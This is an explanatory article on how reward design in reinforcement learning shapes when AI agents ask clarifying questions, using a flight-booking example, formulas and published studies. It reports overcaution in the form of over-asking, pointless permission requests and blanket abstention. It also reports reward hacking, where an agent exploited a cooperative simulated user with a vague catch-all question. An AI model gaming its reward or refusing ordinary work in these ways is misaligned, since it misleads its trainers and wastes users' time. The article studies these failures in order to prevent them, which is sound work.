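# How Rewards Distort the Way AI Agents Ask for Help

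## How a question becomes part of an agent's reward

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a booking system. People often leave something out when they instruct an agent. For example, a user might ask for "the Friday flight" when the airline has two that day, at 9:10 and 17:40. The agent can guess which one the user means, or it can ask a clarifying question, which seeks missing information from the user or another person before or during a task.

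Developers can train agents to ask questions, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes behaviour that earns higher rewards more common. If asking a question changes the reward, training affects how often the agent asks and what it asks about. The agent may learn to ask when it should, but it may also learn to ask out of habit, to ask for things it already knows, or never to ask.

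### Attempts, rewards and updates

Reinforcement learning for a language model runs in a loop. The model receives a task and produces an attempt, which includes its reasoning, tool calls, any questions it asks, and a final answer or action. A program or another model scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of high-scoring attempts slightly more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts slightly less probable.

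Reinforcement learning can train a model without showing it how to do the task. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and proper formatting, but not for how it reasoned. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Similarly, when an agent is rewarded only for its results, training makes whatever it did in a high-scoring attempt more likely, including asking a pointless question.

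Many experiments on asking use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *APR* (2026), a paper on trimming models' reasoning, describes as the mainstream method. Under GRPO the model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the algorithm compares the attempts with each other:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

GRPO gives an attempt a positive score if its reward is above the mean and a negative score if it is below. The same score applies to every word of the attempt, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so GRPO by itself does not distinguish a question that helped from one in the same attempt that didn't.

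In the flight example, suppose the right booking earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. This user wants the 17:40. Out of eight attempts, two ask and then book correctly (0.9 each), three guess the 17:40 (1 each) and three guess the 9:10 (0 each). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, asking scores +0.64, the lucky guess +0.86 and the unlucky guess −1.29.

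So the lucky guess scores higher than asking, because all eight attempts face the same user with the same wish. Asking scores higher only on average over many tasks. If half of all users want the morning flight and the groups are otherwise alike, guessing the 17:40 averages about −0.21, while asking stays at +0.64.

GRPO also learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts earn the same reward, because every score is then zero. *APR* describes a variant that discards groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. An agent that never asks questions also has no successful questions to learn from. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, seem to have run into this problem with a relative of GRPO. They trained a simulated household robot to fetch one particular cup when the instruction just said "the cup".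 With a reward for success and a small penalty for each time step, the agent asked no questions and completed none of the tasks.

### Three ways to pay for a question

The most obvious way to make a question part of the reward is to give the agent a bonus or a penalty for asking it. Ramrakhya and colleagues added a bonus for each question that helped identify the object and a penalty for each question over a set limit. Success in unfamiliar scenes reached 89.8%, compared with 34.9% when they rewarded only intermediate steps such as picking up the right cup. The agent still asked 2.6 times as many questions as the tasks required.

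*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) went further and rewarded only the asking. It trained an agent on roughly 25,000 synthetic dialogues about hotels, restaurants and trains, but gave no reward for a correct booking. Half of the reward was for using the right format, which included a marked-off question. The other half came from a second language model, which gave 1 for a good question and 0 for a poor one or none. An agent with nothing to ask therefore could not earn full marks on either half.

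Task success rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.12 turns to 5.82, even though one would expect the agent to keep asking questions. These results are good evidence that questions help when requests are ambiguous, but weak evidence that the agent learned when not to ask. The team built its training dialogues around ambiguity and reported success and conversation length, but not how often the agent asked questions when requests were clear. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that without a penalty for unnecessary questions, the agent could learn to ask long or repetitive ones.

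AskBench, a benchmark and training scheme from Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, has a reward with more parts. The team took questions in mathematics and medicine, removed or blurred some details, and kept a checklist of what was now missing. While the agent is supposed to be gathering information, it earns:

- −2 for answering instead of asking
- −0.8 for a question that touches nothing on the checklist
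- 0.8 for a question that covers part of the checklist
- 1 for a question that covers all of it

On the last turn, the agent's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −2 for asking another question. Accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 0.332 to 0.615.

The training had a drawback, which appeared on a separate set of tasks that included some clear ones. The original model answered every clear task directly. After training, that share fell to 0.625, and it was 0.500 for a sister model trained to catch false claims in the user's request. All the published rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there were probably very few of these tasks, and the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is unsurprising, though, because every question in the training set had something wrong with it, so the agent had no practice at answering a good request without questioning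 it.

Partial credit is a less direct way to reward asking: the agent earns less for asking or abstaining than for a right answer, but more than for a wrong one. Training on mathematics often gives no partial credit. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a matching answer earned 1 and anything else 0, so a wrong guess scored the same as admitting ignorance. Suppose the flight agent instead earns 1 for the right booking, 0 for the wrong one, and 0.6 for stopping to ask. Guessing between two equally likely bookings earns 0.5 on average, so the agent does better to ask. Asking is still better when the agent is 55% sure, and an agent that is bad at working out what its users want can earn 0.6 every time without ever improving. With these three rewards, guessing earns more on average only when the agent is more than 60%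 sure.

The remaining way a question can affect an agent's reward is through human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and that model supplies the reward. How much a question raises or lowers the reward therefore depends on the raters' preferences, without anyone setting the amount directly.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that annotators' preferences discourage clarifying questions, because annotators usually see only a single reply and a question looks incomplete next to a full, confident answer. This explanation was speculative, but it fits an earlier finding, cited in *STaR-GATE* (2024), that training on human feedback is associated with fewer follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues proposed rating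 the conversation only after the user has replied and the model has given its next answer, with ties going to the direct answer. This raised F1, a measure of answer quality that combines precision and recall, by about 5% over standard rating.

A rater can also favor clarifying questions, particularly if it is a language model with instructions. Under the judge prompt in the DeepSeek-R1 supplement, asking for clarification counts as more helpful than answering on assumptions when a request is ambiguous.

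### Who answers the questions

A question doesn't help an agent until someone answers it, and training needs a great many answers. Zhao and colleagues trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per prompt, which comes to 256,000 conversations if the batch size counts prompts. Hiring people for that is hardly practical, so another language model plays the user. Developers give this simulated user the missing information, hide it from the agent, and have the simulated user reply whenever the agent asks. In the flight example, the hidden information might be that the user wants the 17:40 because they have meetings until three.

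The developers' other instructions to the simulated user also matter a good deal. Zhao and colleagues tell it to answer only the immediate question, to phrase the answer as a real person would, and to volunteer nothing. The prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) limits the reply to one sentence, or "That is irrelevant" if the background information does not cover the question. Ramrakhya and colleagues' simulated user can only reply yes or no, which let them compute the replies in advance. The simulated user in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) is more generous and, as soon as the agent asks, supplies the facts that the experimenters removed from the task. That setup can show whether an agent asks, but it shows much less about whether the agent asks well.

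The agent may also learn the habits of one particular simulator. The simulator in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) stays fixed throughout training. Zhang and colleagues used one simulator for training and a different one for testing, partly to guard against this. In both cases the replies still don't come from people, and Zhao and colleagues concede that their simulated user may follow idealized conversational norms. A real traveller might give a vague answer, such as "the usual one", or reply too late, after the fare has gone up.

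### One useful question and four failures

"There are two flights on Friday, at 9:10 and 17:40. Which one do you want?" is a useful question because the agent cannot find the answer anywhere else, and a wrong booking causes the user far more trouble than a five-second reply.

Over-asking means asking a question when the expected benefit of the answer is too small to justify interrupting the user. Suppose the user took the evening flight on nineteen of the last twenty trips, and the airline refunds any cancellation within a day. A sensible agent would book the 17:40 evening flight and tell the user. An agent that has learned to avoid every risk of a wrong answer would still ask which flight to book.

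A routine offer is a question that the agent asks after every request and that has little to do with the task, such as "Would you like me to look for a hotel as well?" after booking a flight. A permission request asks whether the agent may take a step, rather than asking for information. "Shall I go ahead and pay?" is reasonable before buying a nonrefundable $900 fare, but it wastes time when the user has just written "book the 17:40 and pay with my card".

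A redundant question has an answer that is already in the agent's context, or that the agent could look up with its tools. For example, a user says "I'm in meetings until three on Friday", and the agent later asks which flight the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues give another example, from a simulated shop, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). A customer asked to swap a pair of sneakers, and the agent asked for confirmation. The customer repeated the request and added, "That's what I asked for." When the agent instead asked about payment at the same point in the conversation, the customer gave the gift card number needed for the order.

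Help-avoidance is failing to ask when the benefit of the answer would outweigh the burden of the question. For example, the agent books the 9:10 without asking, and the user finds out on Thursday night. This is the easiest failure to miss because the transcript contains no bad question.

Correcting one of these problems can cause another. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions separately, and warns that an unscaled penalty on irrelevant questions would push models towards making assumptions. Its penalty starts small and grows as the user reveals more.

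### Where a failure comes from

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Deng and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments. Their reward measured how much an exchange with the user raised the probability that the model gave to the user's true goal. Their simulated user was cooperative, and answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next piece of the goal. The agent soon asked little else, so it earned high rewards in training but did badly where it had to find out something specific. The team then switched to a strict simulated user that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

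A bad question does not prove reward hacking, however, because the agent may simply lack the skill to ask well. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which of several things a speaker means. Before any training on the task, when no reward had taught it to ask badly, the model's questions did not help. Its accuracy was 0.782, compared with 0.792 for a method that never asks, and because each question carried a penalty, its reward was also lower (0.486 compared with 0.584). After training on worked examples, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and its reward rose to 0.938.

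GRPO training then started from that competent model. In one run, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. The model had the skill and lost it, so more worked examples would be an odd first remedy. The final reward, 0.881, was also lower than the starting model's. Skipping questions therefore did not raise the reward, and the problem more likely lies in how the run explored and updated. The vague questions that Deng and colleagues found did raise the reward, so the fix there had to change what earned reward.

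The cause can also be a sentence in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the agent, or in the task itself. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* adds a line to its tasks saying that critical information may be missing and that the agent should ask for it. The strongest optional wording in AskBench says that the query is likely incomplete and that the model must ask before answering. An agent given such a line is following instructions when it questions a clear request. Deleting the line and rerunning the same tasks shows whether it is the cause. This is worth doing before changing the reward, because a penalty strong enough to override the line might also teach the agent to disregard its instructions.

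## Calculating when a reward makes asking pay

A designer can predict many of these failures before training with a few lines of algebra, by comparing what the agent earns on average from answering at once with what it earns from asking. The comparison takes six numbers, on a scale where a right answer earns 1:

- p, the chance of being right without asking
- q, the chance of being right after an answer to the question
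- w, the penalty for a wrong answer
- a, the credit for asking and then stopping
- c, the cost of a question
- b, a bonus for asking

The designer sets w, a, c and b. The other two quantities depend on the agent and its tasks. To estimate them, the designer can run the untrained agent on a sample of tasks, once with questions switched off and once with a question forced before every answer. The flight numbers below are made up for illustration.

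### Asking and stopping

In some training setups nobody replies, so the attempt ends when the agent asks or admits that it doesn't know. The agent then earns a. If it answers instead, it earns 1 with probability p and loses w with probability 1 − p, which averages p(1 + w) − w. Asking and stopping beats answering when a is larger than that, or:

p < (a + w) ÷ (1 + w)

With a = 0.3 and w = 0, the agent does better to stop and ask whenever p is below 0.3. Faced with two equally likely flights, it guesses. With w = 1 the threshold rises to 0.65 and the same agent asks, although the credit for asking hasn't changed. (If the reward also includes a bonus or a cost for the question, a + b − c takes the place of a.)

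The same formula works on published rewards. When a and w are both zero, the threshold is zero and stopping to ask never raises the expected reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". It proposes telling the model that each mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which sets the threshold at t. A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9, and one of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3).

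TruthRL, an earlier training scheme, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 puts the threshold at 0.99, so a model that is right 98% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong would score higher by never answering. Each fixed penalty gives only one threshold, and changing it generally means retraining, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

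The AskBench reward from Zhao and colleagues has quite different thresholds on the last turn and on earlier turns. On the last turn, a = −2 and w = 1, so the threshold is −0.5 and another question can never earn more than answering. On earlier turns, even a question that misses the checklist earns 1.2 more than answering, whatever p is. This extra reward for asking may partly explain why the trained model stopped answering some clear tasks directly.

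### Asking and continuing

When a simulated user replies, the agent can ask, read the reply and then answer. On average it earns q(1 + w) − w − c + b. This beats answering at once when:

(q − p)(1 + w) + b > c

Suppose p = 0.6, q = 0.9, w = 0 and b = 0. The answer is worth 0.3, so asking is worthwhile at c = 0.1 but not at c = 0.4. Setting w = 1 doubles the value of the answer to 0.6, which makes asking worthwhile at c = 0.4 too. A designer who adjusts the penalty for wrong answers therefore also has to look at c, the deduction for asking.

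For the traveller who took the evening flight on nineteen of the last twenty trips, p is about 0.95 and q is 1. With c = 0.1, the agent should book the evening flight without asking when w = 0, but any w above 1 makes it ask.

If b exceeds c, even a worthless question increases the agent's total reward. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, ten pointless questions earn as much as a correct booking. Even a question that makes the agent less accurate increases its total reward, as long as the expected reward lost through lower accuracy is smaller than b − c.

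If the agent can either stop or continue after asking, it compares acting without asking, asking and then stopping, and asking and then continuing. In the example with p = 0.6, q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, asking and then finishing the job yields 0.8. A credit of 0.95 for stopping would yield 0.85 after subtracting c, so the agent would learn to ask a question and abandon the booking.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, used nearly this reward, subtracting a penalty per question and a penalty per word from answer quality on a 100-point scale. They also measured how asking affected the untrained model's answers by forcing the model, Gemma 2 9B, to ask. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, quality rose from 52.25 to 62.70. That gain of about 10 points justifies asking if the penalty per question is 2, but not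 if it is 20. On clear questions, quality fell from 71.52 to 68.85, so q was below p and asking would have lowered the reward even with no penalty.

Berant and colleagues then trained the model with the costs written into its prompt. On a separate set of general-knowledge questions, it asked less often at higher costs, as the formula predicts, going from 54.78% of conversations at a cost of 0 to 42.71% at 2 and 18.34% at 20. Its individual decisions were less reliable. When raising the cost from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the model made the right change 45% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, asked more often as the stated cost rose, from 23.58% to 49.59%, so writing a cost into the prompt evidently doesn't replace including it in the reward.

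### Chow's rule and the value of information

The formula for asking and stopping is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition systems that can reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's model as minimizing expected loss. If an error loses 1 point and a rejection loses d, the system should reject whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − d of being right. For an agent, a wrong answer earns 1 + w less than a right one, and stopping earns 1 − a less. Dividing the second loss by the first gives d = (1 − a)/(1 + w), and 1 − d is the threshold above. With a = 0.3 and w = 1, d is 0.35 and the threshold is again 0.65.

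Chow's rule treats a rejection as the end of the matter. A clarifying question brings back an answer, and the agent has to work out beforehand what that answer is likely to be worth. This is the value of information: how much better the agent's best action is expected to do once it has the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work of 1961 and to Ronald Howard's of 1966. They calculate it for a language model as follows:

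1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities.
3. For each possible reply to a question, it revises the probabilities and finds the best action again.
4. It averages those new payoffs, weighted by how likely each reply is, and subtracts the payoff from step 2.

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, and stops asking when no question's value exceeds c. If an action can only be right or wrong, the calculation reduces to (q − p)(1 + w).

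Information has value in this sense only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the evening flight, and it asks whether the Friday meeting is important. A yes would raise that chance to 85%, a no would lower it to 55%, and the two replies are equally likely. The agent books the evening flight either way and is right 70% of the time, the same as if it hadn't asked. But the question still reduces the agent's uncertainty by about 0.08 bits on average, so an agent rewarded for reducing uncertainty would earn a reward for asking it.

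The value of information also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game in which correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so the same improvement in accuracy was worth ten times as much in the medical version. With a 0.01 deduction for each question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold.

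### Which term causes which failure

The last column is for the designer's own numbers. The values of p and q differ so much between clear and ambiguous tasks that it is worth filling in the table once for each.

| Term | Flight illustration | Warning sign | Likely failure | Your reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 for a new user, 0.95 for a regular | p is low on nearly every training task | Over-asking on clear requests | |
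| q | 1 with a clear reply | q is barely above p on ambiguous tasks | Help-avoidance, since the agent's questions don't help | |
| w | 0 or 1 | (a + w)/(1 + w) is above p on ordinary tasks, or (q − p)(1 + w) is above c when q − p is tiny | Asking to avoid risk; needless permission requests | |
| a | 0.3 | Asking and stopping earns more than asking and finishing | Asking and abandoning the task | |
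| c, too high | 0.4 | c is above (q − p)(1 + w) + b on ambiguous tasks | Help-avoidance | |
| c, too low | 0 | A question costs less than looking the answer up | Redundant questions | |
| b | 0.2 | b is above c | Routine offers and redundant questions | |

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the credit a to control how often a model abstains. It is easy to set this credit too generously. For example, the model in *Abstain-R1* (2026) lost much of its accuracy on answerable questions when it was not penalized for wrongly abstaining.

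Permission requests fall under w because the penalty for an unwanted purchase may be very large. Suppose the user has just written "book the 17:40 and pay with my card", the agent is 99% sure that it may pay, and the penalty for an unauthorized payment is 20. Asking again is worth 0.01 × 21 = 0.21, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for asking. The designer probably meant to prevent reckless spending, but the large penalty also makes a pointless "Shall I go ahead?" worthwhile for the agent.

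A reward can favor asking a redundant question over looking up the answer, as well as over guessing. If each tool call lowers the reward by 0.05 and questions carry no penalty, the agent gets a higher reward by asking the user for a date than by opening the calendar where the date is written down.

A routine offer comes after the booking and can't affect it, so q equals p and the offer increases the agent's expected reward only if b is greater than c. When b and c are both zero, the reward does nothing to remove a habit of making such offers that the agent already had.

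The bonus b need not be the same for every question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about incomplete software bug reports, and scored each question partly by whether the full report contained its answer. Redundant questions would also pass that test, so the scheme filters them out first. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards questions whose replies change the agent's next action, and raises a similar concern about broad questions that draw long replies.

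*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* gives a bonus for asking only when a request is labelled ambiguous. On those requests, asking adds 0.30 to the reward and not asking subtracts 0.30. On requests labelled clear, asking subtracts 0.30 and not asking leaves the reward unchanged. So b is effectively 0.60 on ambiguous requests, and c is 0.30 on clear ones. The agent therefore gets no bonus for asking about clear requests, provided someone has labelled every training task correctly.

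Choosing c is a separate problem, partly because the best time to ask depends on more than the agent's uncertainty, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows.

### Where training departs from the calculation

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the formula for asking and stopping directly. Their agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could answer a school mathematics problem or say "I don't know". It was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so with a = 0 the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They then trained it with penalties on either side of that figure:

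| Penalty | Break-even p | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 0.37 | Abstained on 1% and 3% of problems |
| 1.9 (one run) | 0.65 | Abstained on 3% |
| 2.9 (one run) | 0.75 | Still answered 94% |
| 9.4 (two runs) | 0.90 | Abstained on 99% or more |

The formula predicted the result correctly for three of the four penalties. It failed at 2.9 because p rose during training. Within 40 steps, the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 0.75, and from then on answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. A designer who measures p only once, before training, will tend to overestimate how often the agent should abstain after its skills improve.

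The result at 9.4 is more worrying. The model abstained even on problems it always got right, which it would have kept answering if it had applied the threshold to each problem separately. Average accuracy predicted whether the model would mostly answer or abstain, but was little help in predicting whether it would tell hard problems from easy ones. These were six runs of one small model, though, and "I don't know" is only a stand-in for a question.

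Bottman and Oblomkov also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which shifts the break-even point. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out an extreme case. Suppose the agent abstains in seven of eight attempts, earning 0 each time, and answers in the other. Under the GRPO formula, the lone answer scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 should put the threshold at 0.82, but once the agent rarely answers, that penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

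An agent can also choose wrongly because it is poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it is 80% confident. Suppose an agent is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, with a = 0.3 and w = 1. Its confidence is above the 0.65 threshold, so it answers and earns 0.2 on average, when stopping would have earned 0.3. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive without ensuring that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of success. Research reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) finds that language models tend to overstate their confidence. Value-of-information methods have the same weakness, since the method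 in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* can only estimate the values of asking and acting from samples that the model itself generates.

Agents also start training with thresholds of their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, with no instructions about when to abstain, switched from abstaining to answering at about 38.6% confidence. A better incentive also doesn't help if none of the agent's attempts includes a question. Even when the agent does ask, a stronger incentive may not produce more questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the ask rate on ambiguous requests from 87.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance because each setting was run only once.

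Both formulas evaluate one question at a time, as does the method of Dong and colleagues. This can go wrong when a task is missing two details. Suppose the user might want either of two dates and either of two flights, all equally likely. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each question subtracts 0.3. Guessing is right 25% of the time. One question raises that to 50%, but the gain of 0.25 is less than the 0.3 penalty, so an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks. Two questions raise it to 100% for a total penalty of 0.6, leaving 0.4, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

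With a learned reward model, nobody has written down a, w, c or b, but the raters' preferences imply values for them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example from WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. A designer can check for this problem by having the reward model score a right answer, a wrong answer and a clarifying question for the same request. If they score 8, 5 and 4, guessing scores higher than asking even when the agent is certain to be wrong. If the question scores 7 instead, the threshold is (7 − 5)/(8 − 5), or about 0.67. These scores only cover a conversation that ends with the question, so estimating c and b also requires scoring conversations in which the user replies and the agent finishes the task.

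## Measuring an agent's questions during training

Training can produce behavior that differs from what the calculation predicts, so a designer also needs to track what the agent asks as it learns. Designers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and run each copy on the same set of tasks.

The easiest number to record is the ask rate, the share of tasks in which the agent asks at least one question. It can be very misleading on its own. Suppose 100 people request a Friday flight and 50 of them leave out the time. One agent asks all 50 of them which flight they want. Another asks this of half the people who left out the time and half the people who gave it. A third asks the 50 people who left out the time whether they also need a hotel. All three agents have an ask rate of 50%, but the first learns all 50 missing times, the second learns 25, and the third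 learns none.

Counting questions only on ambiguous tasks doesn't fix this. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when the answer is valuable, compared several methods on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Methods that asked about equally often on the vague instructions differed substantially in how often they correctly chose whether to ask or answer across the whole mix. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, one untrained baseline asked more often on clear requests than on ambiguous ones.

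A low ask rate is also hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish an agent that missed a gap in the request from one that noticed the gap and stated an assumption, such as "I've booked the 17:40, since you usually fly in the evening." *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, uses a language model to sort responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap.

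### What to log at each checkpoint

A more useful log includes:

- the ask rate on ambiguous tasks and the ask rate on clear tasks
- selectivity, which is the ask rate on ambiguous tasks minus the ask rate on clear tasks
- question precision, the share of questions that target a real gap
- question recall, the share of real gaps that the agent asks about
- the share of questions that repeat an earlier question or ask for something the agent already has or could look up
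- the position of each question in the episode
- task success with and without a question, separately for ambiguous and clear tasks

The two ask rates are still needed alongside selectivity, because selectivity is zero both for an agent that always asks and for one that never does. The number of questions per task matters too. The trained model in *Asking What Matters* matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 41% fewer questions, a difference an ask rate wouldn't capture if both models asked something on every task. The paper also separates whether an answer would help from whether the user can give it. For example, a traveller can say which flight they want but probably doesn't know which fare code the airline uses.

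The timing of a question matters because an answer can come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* inserted missing facts at chosen points in long tasks. When the goal was missing, supplying it early gave a pass@3 of 0.78, meaning that at least one of three attempts succeeded on 78% of tasks. After 10% of the work, supplying the goal had lost nearly all its value. Missing inputs, such as which file to use, were still worth supplying until about halfway through. Past the midpoint, an answer of any kind left the agent worse off than if it had never asked. Because the experiment set the timing, these results measure the value of an answer at each point rather than how well agents choose when to ask. It is useful to log whether each question came before the first action that depended on its answer, which in the flight example is the payment.

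Measuring success requires checking whether the agent respected the user's restrictions, including any the request left out, as well as whether it finished the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It used 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones. When the request left out a restriction, such as which data the agent was allowed to open, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, about the same as with full instructions (77.0%). But every completed run on these incomplete requests broke the missing restriction, which a log that recorded only whether the agent finished would not have shown.

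Comparing success rates in episodes with and without a question can be misleading, because the agent chooses when to ask. If it asks mostly on hard tasks, its success rate may be lower in episodes with questions even if every question helped. Rerunning an episode without the answer is a better test of whether the question mattered.

Huang and colleagues estimated the gain from asking without having anyone answer the agents' questions. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain depends on how often the agent asks and how much the information helps when it does. An agent that asks in 40% of runs and gains 10 points in those runs gains 4 points overall. An agent that asks in only 20% of runs but gains 50 points in them gains 10 points overall. They estimated a gain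 of 24.1 points when the goal was missing but only 3.2 when a restriction was missing, because agents rarely asked about restrictions. These estimates are probably optimistic, since they assume that the user supplies everything the agent needs.

Combining these measures into one score for choosing the best checkpoint can penalize useful questions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of household robots, divides accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. An extra question improves this score only if it raises the chance of success by more than the current score, so questions have to help more as the robot gets better. For a robot with a score of 0.3, a question has to add more than 30 percentage points. For one with a score of 0.9, it has to add more than 90, so even a question that raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% lowers the score.

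### Building a probe set

A probe set is a fixed set of tasks, kept out of training, for which the designer knows whether the agent should ask a question. The most informative probe sets use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent gets one particular fact. If the agent asks only when the fact is missing, the missing fact is the likely reason. If the clear and ambiguous tasks are unrelated, the agent might instead be reacting to differences in length, subject or style.

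A pair for the flight agent can grow into a set of four:

- "Book the 17:40 on Friday." The agent should not ask which flight the user wants.
- "Book the Friday flight", with flights at 9:10 and 17:40. The agent should ask.
- "Book the Friday flight", on a route with only one flight that day. The time is missing but makes no difference, so the agent should not ask.
- "Book the Friday flight", with two flights and a calendar entry that says "take the 17:40". The agent should look at the calendar.

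The single-flight version guards against agents that react to any missing detail. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this idea in *From Questions to Decisions*. An agent makes plans, such as delivery routes and staff rotas, while an operator holds facts that are missing from the records. The benchmark pairs facts that change the best plan with "twins" that look just as important but don't change it. For example, "vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00" changes the best plan in one task, but its twin, "vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40", does not. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so most of their questions did not depend on whether the answer would change the plan.

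Tang and colleagues use an optimization program to decide which facts matter. It finds the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds, then calculates how much that plan could lose. In a candy-blending task, accounting for the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent doesn't need to ask about the price.

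How much a fact matters can also depend on what else the agent knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 matters a lot to an agent that has only the records, but very little to one that knows every other hidden fact. A probe with several gaps therefore needs more careful labels than a probe with one.

The designer can build probe pairs from existing tasks:

1. Choose a task that the agent completes reliably when it has all the facts.
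2. Remove one fact that changes the right action, and leave the wording, tools and scoring otherwise alone.
3. Look for the fact everywhere else the agent might find it. AM-Bench's procedure compares requests, tool names, tool descriptions and even error messages for this reason.
4. Run both versions with questions switched off. Success should stay high on the complete version and drop to the level of guessing on the incomplete one.
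5. Score both versions against the original goal.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) provides a pipeline for making incomplete variants of existing long tasks, along with 285 tasks. The models tested differed most in how good their questions were, how much they over-asked and how often they misread the reply. An agent that misreads replies can have perfect recall and still fail, so its success rate after receiving the right answer is worth logging.

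Paired tasks also help to diagnose failures. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), agents started from the same state twice, once with the full task and once with one requirement removed, such as the rule for which box an object belongs in. In the simulated science lab, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded with the full task but failed with the incomplete one in 62 pairs. It asked no questions in 59 of those failures, so bad questions could explain at most three.

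The set has to be large enough to show a change. With eight clear tasks, as Zhao and colleagues seem to have had, one task moves the ask rate by 12.5 percentage points. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each ask rate is at most 5 points, so a change of 3 points between two checkpoints is probably noise. The designer should also keep the simulated user fixed. In the study by Tang and colleagues, after an agent submitted a wrong plan, 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 43% of human operators' replies.

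### HiL-Bench

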